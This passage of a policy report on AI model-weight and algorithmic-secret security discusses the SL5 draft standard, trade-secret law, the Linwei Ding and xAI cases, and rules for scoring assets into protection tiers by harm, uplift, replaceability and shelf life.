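The level depends on a person's access to covered models and security-critical infrastructure, and the stated criteria don't include knowledge of algorithmic insights. A researcher who knew the company's best training recipe but had no access to the weights could therefore end up at a low level. A developer that adopts the five levels should probably add knowledge of its most valuable insights as a separate reason to assign someone a higher level.

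The building rules could have the opposite effect. All equipment on the isolated network, and every place where people use it, must be inside a physically hardened area called a "Red Zone". Two authorised people must be present there at all times. Only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4, needs continuous supervision by someone at SenL-5.

Read literally, this requires an ordinary researcher on the wider network to have either a weights custodian's clearance or a constant escort. Most technical staff could end up at SenL-5, in which case the five levels would do little to distinguish them. Thiergart and colleagues define the levels in more detail in a separate document, which may address this. A developer should settle this before copying the scheme, because it determines how many people need the most expensive vetting.

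Private companies cannot investigate people as governments do, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5, the highest level. They suggest that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

### Building rules depend on whether ideas are in scope

The rules for Red Zones come from ICD 705, the US government's standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. They include soundproofing, shielding against radio signals, a ban on wireless devices, and continuous walls, floors and ceilings. Thiergart and colleagues would apply only some of ICD 705's rules, depending on whether the developer mainly wants to stop the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also wants to prevent sabotage, dangerous behaviour by AI systems and the theft of algorithmic secrets.

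Their section on facilities does not sort the individual rules by threat, but soundproofing plausibly protects insights rather than weights. A frontier model has too many weights for anyone to steal it by hearing them read aloud. An eavesdropper could learn a training recipe from a single meeting, though, so meeting rooms matter as much as server rooms if insights are in scope.

The developer has to make this choice early because hardened buildings take years to prepare. A developer that builds to protect only its weights and later moves its insights into the top tier might have to rebuild. It would be sensible to decide before construction begins which insights could ever need SL5, even if none needs it yet.

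The building rules protect "covered models and secrets", but it is unclear whether "secrets" includes algorithmic insights or means only items such as cryptographic keys. A developer using the draft should write its own definition of the term.

This version covers only measures with long lead times, so SL5 may still need controls for source code and datasets even though the draft includes none. The draft does require staff to hold all external data in a separate staging area until it passes screening for material designed to corrupt a model. That rule protects the integrity of the developer's models and has little to do with keeping datasets secret.

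The task force behind the draft wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could adopt it within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, forecasts that on the default path SL5 would probably not be ready before AI systems reached the thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's declaration of November 2026, which rests on expectations, is consistent with that forecast. A developer that wants SL5 for its top tier should therefore also decide what protection it will accept until SL5 is available, and whether it will keep training more capable models in the meantime.

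### Can an outsider work out an asset's tier?

An outsider can partly work out what protection the weights of a released Claude model should have. Anthropic commits to discussing in its Risk Reports which thresholds it believes it has crossed and whether it meets the corresponding recommendations, so the outsider can look up each threshold and find the promised protection. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the security of model weights. The outsider still has to rely on Anthropic's judgement about what the model can do and on its account of the controls. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting.

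No published threshold applies to training recipes, so an outsider has no starting point for classifying one. The draft SL5 Standard leaves a similar gap by letting each organisation decide which models are covered, so two companies could follow it faithfully and give equally capable models different protection.

Anthropic said in 2024 that it described its planned controls only in general terms to avoid weakening its defences. It gave a different reason for withholding information about its research. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, with many details removed at the company's request. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the causes of the speed-up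 were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could show other developers how to go faster, which he argued would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

If McCandlish is right, some algorithmic insights belong in a framework for catastrophic risk. A thief who stole them would get the same roadmap, probably in more detail than METR would have published. Yet Anthropic's policy assigns these insights no security level. The company may protect them well in practice, but outsiders can't tell from its published framework.

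Developers have good reason not to publish a complete list of assets and tiers, because an attacker could use it to find valuable items with weak protection. Publishing the classification rules is less risky. A developer could state which kinds of asset it classifies, what would move an asset to a higher tier, and which class of attacker each tier should stop, without naming any particular insight or describing its controls. That would still reveal something to an attacker, but a capable one could guess most of it.

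An outside reviewer could check the rest. Anthropic already plans to show reviewers nearly complete Risk Reports and ask them to comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. It requires a full review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. A developer could give the same reviewers its asset list and ask whether similar assets had received similar tiers.

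The value of such a review would depend on what the reviewer could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. For a review of tiers, the developer would need to let the reviewer report a serious gap even if the reviewer could not name the asset.

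## Decide whether the tiers serve the company, the public or both

Anthropic's framework protects weights because their theft could lead to a catastrophe, but McCandlish also gave a commercial reason for redacting METR's analysis. Most developers probably keep secrets for both kinds of reasons. Governments also want to keep valuable technology away from rival countries. A developer should decide which of these purposes its tiers serve before it writes any criteria, because the same asset can belong in the top tier for one purpose and the bottom tier for another.

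### What the law counts as a trade secret

A company has a commercial reason to protect anything that earns money because its competitors lack it. U.S. trade-secret law covers roughly this category. The main federal statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which Congress amended in 2016 so that owners could sue in federal court. To qualify, information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

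Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering, which is working out how something was made by studying it. A developer therefore has no trade-secret claim against a rival that works out a method from a released model's behavior, though it may have a claim for breach of contract. The cut-offs in the web-filtering example could be a trade secret, but not the published idea of filtering web text. A combination of well-known elements can also qualify as a trade secret, even if none of them would alone.

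The statute does not require labels, but they help in court. A label is evidence that the company took measures to keep the information secret and that the employee knew it was secret. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise AI companies to define their trade secrets clearly in employment agreements and to give each person only the access their role requires. They also recommend recovering devices, checking logs and getting a sworn statement when someone leaves. A tier scheme can supply the definitions, provided the company acts on them. If the company stamps every file "confidential", employees can't tell from the stamp which files are secret, and a defendant can point this out.

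Reasonable measures need not be the best available. A company can preserve its legal rights with ordinary access controls and contracts, which would barely slow down a state intelligence service. The law also works mostly after the fact. A court can award damages or order a rival to stop using a method, but it can't recall a model that someone has posted online. A tier chosen only to protect the company's legal position could be far too low for a dangerous asset.

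### Harm to the public and advantage to a rival state

The public-safety reason for a tier is to protect people who have no stake in the company. If a thief used a stolen model to help make a biological weapon, the victims would lose far more than the developer, and the model's market value would not indicate the size of their loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some algorithmic insights might also lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, so this reason can apply to methods as well as weights.

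National advantage is a separate concern, because a stolen chip design might strengthen a rival state without harming any bystander. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The complaint mostly concerned distillation, which requires no break-in. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreign actors who extract key features of closed American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

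*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues for protecting models that companies use only internally. China could use a stolen model in military or cyber operations, or distil it into smaller models to get around American limits on chip exports. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, worry most about the theft of a model that can automate AI research. They think China's stronger energy infrastructure and willingness to build at scale could then tip the balance of technological power in its favour.

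China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations. It points out that Chinese companies release models at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and claims that some Chinese models are ahead in certain abilities. This does not settle whether anyone copied anything. But if the gap is as small as the ministry claims, a theft would give China less of an advantage than American officials fear.

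Governments have tried before to separate national security from commerce. In *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission on China that people had hoped, around the time of a meeting between Presidents Obama and Xi, that China might agree not to use cyberespionage for commercial gain. He hears less optimism about such restraint today.

National advantage makes a poor criterion by itself because almost anything useful to a developer would be useful to a rival country. It also depends on where the developer is, since a French or Chinese company would have different rivals in mind. A developer that wants to include it should ask specifically what a foreign state could do with the asset. Otherwise, most of the inventory could end up in the top tier for this reason alone.

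### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

A US criminal case shows how differently the commercial and national reasons for protection can fare in court. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

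The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models. They covered its own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The jury's findings did not involve model weights. A developer that designs its own chips or computing clusters should therefore add those designs to its inventory, since the entries for models, data and research don't really cover them.

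Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. Economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding argued before trial that no government had sponsored him. District Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute does not require sponsorship, according to an order quoted by Courthouse News.

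Jurors at the January 2026 trial had more than 100 Google documents to consider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding's defence relied heavily on the argument that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

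Judge Chhabria let the theft convictions stand. In his June order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his new company, Zhisuan. In August, however, he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge said nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. He said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money from the government.

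On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He said the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. By October 2026 the Justice Department was appealing the decision on espionage, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

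In addition to the criminal case, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October, alleging that Zhisuan had engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. It used a law that the government had first applied only in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. One of the companies, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the sanctions severely harmed the rights of Chinese businesses.

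Both sets of charges concerned the same theft from Google, and the espionage charges failed for lack of proof about whom Ding meant to benefit. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the material as the part of Google that is hard to replicate. A developer cannot know a future thief's motives when it assigns a tier, so it has to consider what the asset would be worth to the most capable organisation that might obtain it, even if the first person to copy it only wants to start a business.

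### The suits over Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had less success in suing a competitor. In September 2025 it accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reports the claim that eight employees who left to join OpenAI took source code for xAI's chatbot Grok and other confidential information. District Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

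xAI's second attempt concentrated on one engineer, Xuechen Li, who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The assets at issue were now mostly in his head. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports xAI's claim that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training, which Li understood from his work on Grok. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked for it and that it had never obtained any xAI trade secrets.

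Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*). She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation. She reasoned that asking candidates about past work is routine, and that treating it as suspicious could expose employers to liability whenever they asked.

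xAI had also sued a former employee directly in August 2025, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Suing the person who took a file may be easier than suing the company that hires them, but an individual can rarely pay for the loss. Lin's rulings turned on what xAI could allege about OpenAI, so they are not evidence that Grok's source code was worthless or badly protected. They do suggest that a developer should not give post-training know-how a low tier in the hope of recovering its losses later.

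### Four assets on which the reasons disagree

For a frontier model that is about to go on sale, all three reasons favour strong protection. They disagree about many other assets.

| Asset | Commercial reason | Public safety | National advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old model that can still help with weapons | Weak, because newer models have replaced it | Strong while no equivalent is freely available | Weak if rival states have something better |
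| A pricing plan | Strong until the launch | None | Very weak |
| A safety technique that rivals ought to adopt | Some, if customers pay for safer models | Usually favours publishing | Mixed, especially if it also makes models more capable |
| An unflattering test result | Strong wish to hide it, with a weaker legal claim | Usually favours disclosure | Favours secrecy if it exposes a weakness in a government system |

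The old model is the most dangerous of these to misclassify. Once it stops earning money, a scheme based on commercial value would let it end up on a cheap storage server, even though it could help with a weapon as much as before. A public-safety scheme would keep it in its original tier until people could easily get the same help elsewhere, or the developer could delete every copy.

A leaked pricing plan might cost the developer a lot of money, though customers could gain if a competitor responded with lower prices. The developer is entitled to keep the plan secret, but putting it in a tier whose stated purpose is to prevent catastrophes would be misleading and would use up controls that a more dangerous asset needs.

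Suppose a developer's researchers find a training method that makes models much less likely to deceive their users. The developer might win customers by keeping the method secret, but publishing it would protect the users of every company that adopted it. The choice is harder when the method also improves performance. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more useful and better at refusing dangerous requests. A developer might also publish a method for building safeguard classifiers but keep its own classifier secret.

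The last case could be a test in which a new model gives wrong medical advice more often than its predecessor. Publishing the result would hurt sales, but avoiding embarrassment does not fit easily with the legal standard, which requires information to be valuable because it is kept from others who could profit from it. A detailed record of failed experiments might meet that standard, because a rival could use it to avoid repeating them. Patients and doctors would want the result itself. Tests of dangerous capabilities need separate treatment, since the details may help an attacker.

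### Why a company may spend too little

A developer that considers only its own losses will tend to underprotect assets whose theft mostly harms other people. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $5 million and create a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs everyone else $1 trillion. The expected public cost is $100 million, which is 20 times the developer's own loss.

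Suppose a security control costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of this theft from 10% to 2%. The developer's expected loss falls by 8% of $5 million, or $400,000 a year, which is less than the control costs, so the developer has a financial reason to turn it down. The public's expected loss falls by 8% of $100 million, or $8 million a year, which brings the total benefit to $8.4 million, more than four times the control's price.

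The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If that chance is 1 in 200,000, the expected public cost falls to $5 million and the control saves only $800,000 in total, so it isn't worth buying. People who disagree about how much to spend on security may be disagreeing about the chance of disaster.

From the public's point of view, a developer may spend too much on protecting purely commercial secrets. For example, if a leaked pricing plan costs the developer $5 million because customers move to a cheaper rival, the customers and the rival gain much of what the developer loses.

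Delaney and Acharya give further reasons to expect companies to underinvest in security. They consider SL5 too expensive for any single company, and they expect strict security to slow research and put off recruits used to an open culture. Some security work, such as fixing flaws in free software that the whole industry uses, benefits competitors who paid nothing for it. Companies may also react only after a breach, when it is too late to build protections that take years.

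One reply is that a theft would damage the developer's reputation. If lost customers raised the developer's cost per theft from $5 million to $30 million, the $2 million control would save it $2.4 million a year and pay for itself. But customers react only to thefts they hear about, and a developer may never find out that someone has copied its weights.

Legal liability could also make the developer count part of the public's losses as its own. Victims would have to prove that the stolen model made a difference to the attack, and no company could pay a $1 trillion judgment. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion. At odds of 1 in 10,000, that is an expected cost of $5 million, compared with $100 million for the public, so the developer would still not count 95% of the expected public cost even if the courts worked perfectly.

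Regulation can require even unprofitable controls, but only for the assets it covers. A rule modelled on today's published thresholds would cover weights and leave most insights to the company's judgement. Governments can also lower the cost of security. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to share intelligence about attackers, help companies reach SL5, and require more disclosure about internal models and security plans.

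The best-supported reply is that many of the same controls also protect things the company already values. If the $2 million control worked equally well for a training recipe whose theft would cost $50 million, the developer would save 8% of $55 million, or $4.4 million a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that ISL1 and ISL2 measures match industry best practice and place little burden on staff. They think ISL3 is probably still achievable within a recognisable corporate structure.

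ISL4 and ISL5 are far more disruptive than the lower levels, so private and public interests are likely to diverge most there. A developer that needs those levels for public safety should budget for them as a cost and not expect a commercial case for them.

### The case for openness

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the public. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and the rest of the field built on it. When developers publish, outsiders can check their claims and find mistakes. Small companies and universities depend on published methods more than the largest developers do. The case for publishing safety techniques is especially strong, because an accident at a company that lacks them could hurt people who never chose to use its models.

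Delaney and Acharya favour strong security and also think too much is hidden. They describe internal models whose dangers the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see. The Cipher Brief piece similarly warns that foreign hackers could know more about these models than American security officials do. Both concerns are about who gets access, and a developer can brief officials or auditors without publishing anything. Delaney and Acharya also suggest letting security firms use a new model in the months before its release to find and repair software flaws.

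This kind of selective access does not answer every argument for openness. The developer or the government still chooses who may check the work, and may leave out critics. It also does not help a small company that wants to build on a method.

A developer that withholds an asset can publish it later, but nobody can undo a publication. This is a good reason to wait when an asset could help with mass killing. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a safety technique, since each month of delay leaves other companies' users without its protection. Reasonable people will still disagree about assets that help both attackers and defenders, because the answer depends on which group would use the information faster.

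### Labels that hide something else

Critics may suspect that developers sometimes cite "safety" to justify keeping commercial secrets. McCandlish's argument for the redactions may be right, but it also suits Anthropic's business. Worse, a developer could use a confidentiality label to conceal misconduct.

US law gives some protection against this. Under the 2016 amendment, people are not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements or give up extra damages and legal fees if they later sue the employee. But hiding a poor safety result may be legal, in which case the immunity would not protect an employee who revealed it.

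Governments have had the same problem with state secrets. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information forbade officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A developer could adopt a similar rule for its safety tiers and give ordinary commercial secrets a separate label that marks them as commercial.

The rule is easier to enforce if each inventory entry records safety and commercial reasons separately. A safety reason should name the harm and explain how theft would lead to it. Someone outside the team that the information might embarrass should approve that reason. The recorded reason can also determine who may lower the tier. For example, the head of sales can decide that a pricing plan no longer needs protection, but should not be able to downgrade an old model that could help with weapons just because secure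 storage is expensive.

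## Choose the criteria and the rule that combines them

A recorded reason for a tier is more useful if a second person, given the same facts, would choose much the same tier. Four criteria cover most of what matters about a theft: how much it could harm people outside the company, how much it would help rivals, how replaceable the asset is, and the asset's shelf life. The developer scores the asset from 1 to 5 on each criterion, then applies a rule that combines the four scores into one tier.

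Harm and uplift need separate scores because an asset such as an old model can rate high on one and low on the other. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists both kinds of damage: thieves redistributing a model without its safeguards, and adversaries erasing a technological lead that could be years long.

### A question and a scale for each criterion

The replaceability scale runs from easy to replace to hard to replace, so that a high score always favours more protection. A developer can move the suggested boundaries below.

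| Score | Harm: how much worse could the thief make things for outsiders than it already can? | Uplift: how much would the asset improve a rival's work? | Difficulty of replacement: how hard would it be for the rival to get an equivalent without stealing? | Shelf life: how long would the rival's advantage last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No worse (a model weaker than one anyone can download) | Not at all (a canteen menu) | It already has one (notes on a published method) | Under a month (the date of next week's launch) |
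| 2 | Minor harm that people recover from | Saves one team some work | It could buy one, or infer it from products | One to three months |
| 3 | Serious harm to many people, but no threat to life | Improves one product | It would need a dedicated project | Three to six months |
| 4 | Deaths, or lasting damage to essential services | Redirects or speeds up its main programme | It would need a large project that might fail | Six to 18 months |
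| 5 | Mass casualties (a model that helps with a biological weapon as no public tool can) | Closes most of its gap with the leader (the full training recipe for a leading model) | No known way (a method that capable rivals have tried and failed to match) | Over 18 months (a chip design that will serve several generations) |

Two people are more likely to agree on a score if each boundary marks a change in kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades attackers' facilities this way, with one boundary between having privileged access to someone else's facility and fully controlling one's own. On the harm scale, the boundary between 3 and 4 is whether people die, which is easier to agree on than whether harm is "significant" or "severe".

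Uplift measures how much an asset would help a rival, but people tend to score what it cost to make. A failed training run may have cost millions of dollars and be of little use to anyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the chips to use a stolen method could sell it to someone who has them, so the rival considered should be the best-equipped organisation likely to end up with the asset. A score from 1 to 5 is only a rough ranking, and numerical estimates of uplift can refine it later.

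Replaceability measures how hard it would be for a thief to get an equivalent asset without stealing it, but people often rate how hard it would be for the owner to recreate it. A dataset with no backup might be hard for the developer to recreate, but that is an availability problem. If a rival could collect the same data from the public web in a week, the dataset scores 1 or 2.

Scorers often judge an asset's shelf life by when their own company expects to stop using it. That date can be much too late if a rival is close to the same discovery, or too early if the company has stopped using a method that would still help others.

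### Count only the harm that theft adds

The harm score should cover only the harm a thief could do with the asset beyond what they could already do with public tools. The usual mistake is to score everything the asset could help someone do. For example, a model may be able to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, but textbooks explain this too, so that ability alone should not raise the model's score.

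The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar test for which risks belong in a safety framework. A model should increase the risk rather than just be an equally effective alternative to existing tools. OpenAI's definition is more precise. It calls an outcome "net new" if existing tools could not produce it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A model that let a lone amateur do what used to take a funded laboratory would therefore count, even though the outcome was already possible.

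The score depends on who steals the asset. Someone without a laboratory may be unable to act on a stolen model's instructions, while a state with a high-containment laboratory may not need them. Scorers should name the plausible thief whose capabilities the asset would increase most, and score the harm that thief could do with it.

Developers also have to choose a baseline. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including human performance, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. For theft, the most sensible baseline is what the thief can download or buy today. A competitor's closed model counts only for what customers can do with it while its safeguards are on, because the thief does not have its weights.

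Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to adjust security for a model that is not meaningfully different from "other publicly available models that have weaker security". Readers could take "publicly available" to include a model that people can reach only through a filtered service, so a developer that borrows this clause should limit it to models whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's Code of Practice permits comparisons with open models when a company sets its security measures.

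If companies compare each new model with the most risk-enabling ones already available, the baseline moves with the market, and they may accept a series of small increases in risk that add up. Williams and colleagues describe this "boiling frog" effect in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. If ten releases in a row each raised the total risk by 2%, each increase might look negligible, but together they would raise it by about 22% (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22).

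The developer can guard against this by scoring harm twice, once against today's public tools and once against those of a fixed year. Today's score should set the tier, because restricting a model that is no more dangerous than a freely available one protects nobody. If today's score falls while the fixed-year score stays high, someone outside the asset's team should check that the public equivalent exists before anyone lowers the tier.

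### Averaging hides the worst score

Averaging the scores gives too little protection to the assets that matter most. An old but dangerous model might score 5 for harm, 1 for uplift and 1 for difficulty of replacement, for an average of 2.3. Leading rivals already have equally good models, but nobody has released one, so a terrorist group could get one only by theft. A product roadmap that scores 1 for harm, 4 for uplift and 3 for difficulty of replacement averages 2.7, so it would get more protection than the model. Using the highest score instead would rank the model above the roadmap, at 5 to 4.

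Giving harm more weight only partly solves the problem. If harm counts for more than about 38% of the total and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the model scores higher than the roadmap. But even at 50%, the model scores only 3, the same as an asset that scores 3 on every criterion. It would reach 5 only if harm were the only criterion counted. Multiplying the scores is worse, since it gives the model 5 and the roadmap 12.

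Averaging also treats each step on the scale as equally large. Harm grows far faster from "minor" (2) to "mass casualties" (5) than the scores do, so a low uplift score should never offset a mass-casualty score.

### The high-water mark and its cost

The US government has long used the highest score. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the method in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. Agencies rate each type of information low, moderate or high, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to the damage a breach could do. A computer system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating for each of these three properties, which NIST calls the high water mark.

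One of NIST's examples is a power plant's control system, which holds sensor data and routine administrative records. Disclosing the sensor data would do no damage, but false or missing data could be disastrous, so it rates high for integrity and availability. The administrative records rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system as a whole therefore starts at low for confidentiality and high for the other two.

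NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) then takes the highest of the three ratings as the overall level, which makes the power plant's system high-impact. This rule is the closer parallel to combining criteria for theft, but NIST's reason for it does not apply here. NIST argues that confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on each other, so a breach of one usually affects the rest. Harm and uplift do not depend on each other in this way. The reason to use the highest score here is that a model that could help kill thousands of people is no less dangerous if it has no commercial value.

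The rule's drawback is that it gives too much the highest rating. The power plant's administrative records are now part of a high-impact system, although nobody thinks they matter much. CNSS, the US committee that sets security rules for national security systems, rejects the overall high-water mark for a similar reason. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) keeps the three ratings separate, so that agencies can choose controls more specifically and have less to adjust afterwards. These systems are some of the government's most sensitive, so the objection is unlikely to come from a wish for weaker security.

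The problem grows with the number of criteria. If there are four criteria, one asset in ten scores a 5 on any given criterion, and the scores are independent, the chance that an asset scores below 5 on all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About 34% of the inventory would then land in the top tier.

### Take the higher of harm and lasting uplift

Much of this crowding comes from treating all four criteria as reasons for protection. Harm and uplift are reasons to protect an asset, but difficulty of replacement and shelf life only affect how much the uplift is worth. For example, an archive of rejected logo designs is impossible to replace and will never go out of date, but it doesn't need protection because it would be of no use to a thief.

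A better rule defines an asset's lasting uplift as the lowest of its scores for uplift, difficulty of replacement and shelf life. The asset's overall score is then the higher of its harm score and its lasting uplift. Ease of replacement should not lower the harm score, because that score already excludes harm a thief could do with public substitutes.

| Invented example | Harm | Uplift | Difficulty of replacement | Shelf life | Average | Highest of four | Higher of harm and lasting uplift |
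|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old but dangerous model | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Product roadmap | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Training recipe | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Rejected logo designs | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 1 |

If one asset in ten again scores 5 on each criterion, this rule can put at most 20% of the inventory in the top tier, however the scores are related. Its weakness is that a single mistaken low score can put a valuable asset in too low a tier. Anyone who gives a 1 or 2 for replacement or shelf life should therefore have to cite evidence, such as a published paper or a rival's product.

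An overall score of 5 puts an asset in the developer's own top tier. It does not automatically mean SL5, because the developer still has to decide which attackers each tier should stop.

### Keep ease of theft out of the score

Multiplying impact by likelihood is a bad way to set tiers, because it can give a trivial asset the same score as a critical one. A press release on everyone's laptop might score 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood of theft, while well-guarded frontier weights score 5 and 1, so both would be rated 5. Security teams often rate risks this way, and it is useful for deciding what to fix first.

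The method is also circular. As the developer secures the weights, they become harder to steal, so their score falls and they seem to need less security. If the developer then removes some of the controls, the score goes back up.

An asset's tier should depend on how much the asset matters, and the tier should determine which attacker the developer tries to stop. The choice of controls should then depend on how easily that attacker could steal the asset. Weights and a training recipe in the same tier might therefore face the same spies but need different controls. Similarly, under NIST's approach, agencies rate impact first and then use the rating together with information about threats and vulnerabilities.

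Combining an asset's value and its difficulty of theft into one score is risky because the two may not rise or fall together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between them for algorithmic insights, though they relied on expert input and examples and reported no correlation coefficient.

Some insights may be so easy to leak that no affordable control would stop the chosen attacker. The developer should then keep them in their tier and record that the protection falls short. Lowering the tier to match the available controls would hide the shortfall from whoever sets the security budget.

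### Record uncertainty and choose the scorers

Most scores will be forecasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so scorers have little actual damage to compare their scores with. Each entry should record a range, the most likely score, the reason for it and the evidence that would change it. For example, if an entry reads "Harm 3 to 5, probably 4, until the biology tests finish in March" instead of just "4", a reviewer can see how uncertain the score is and when to revisit it.

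For harm, it seems sensible to set the tier from the highest score in the range, because nobody can recall stolen weights. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For uplift, the most likely score is usually enough, because a mistake mainly hurts the company that made it. If scorers used the highest score for every criterion, the top tier would soon fill up again.

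At least two people should score each asset independently before they discuss it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had their experts complete a structured assessment before the study's workshop. One scorer should know the asset well, and the other should come from outside its team, because owners may overrate their own work or underrate it to avoid inconvenient controls. Neither is likely to know enough about weapons to score harm for a frontier model, so a specialist in the relevant danger should give that score.

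A one-point difference between scorers is tolerable, and for harm the higher score can stand until the difference is resolved. A larger difference usually means that the scorers imagined different thieves or used different baselines, so they should compare those before debating the score. NIST requires senior officials to take part in categorisation across the organisation. In a company, senior managers could settle the remaining disputes and approve exceptions to the rule. In the power plant example, managers raised the confidentiality rating from low to moderate because they thought the formula understated what an intruder could learn about the system.

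The developer should try the scales on a few dozen varied assets before using them on the whole inventory. High agreement between scorers can be misleading if most of the assets are trivial. If two scorers each rated 80% of the assets as 1 at random, they would both give that rating to about 64% of the assets. Agreement on assets that at least one scorer rated 3 or higher is a better test of whether the scales are clearly worded.

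## Rank model weights: size, training compute or capability

A developer needs test results to score a model's harm and uplift, but it must decide how to guard the model before anyone can test it. Lawmakers and export officials have a similar problem and have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another common measure is the parameter count, the number of values the model learns, most of which are weights. Both give a useful early warning, but the final tier should depend on what a thief could do with the model.

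### Why rule-makers count operations

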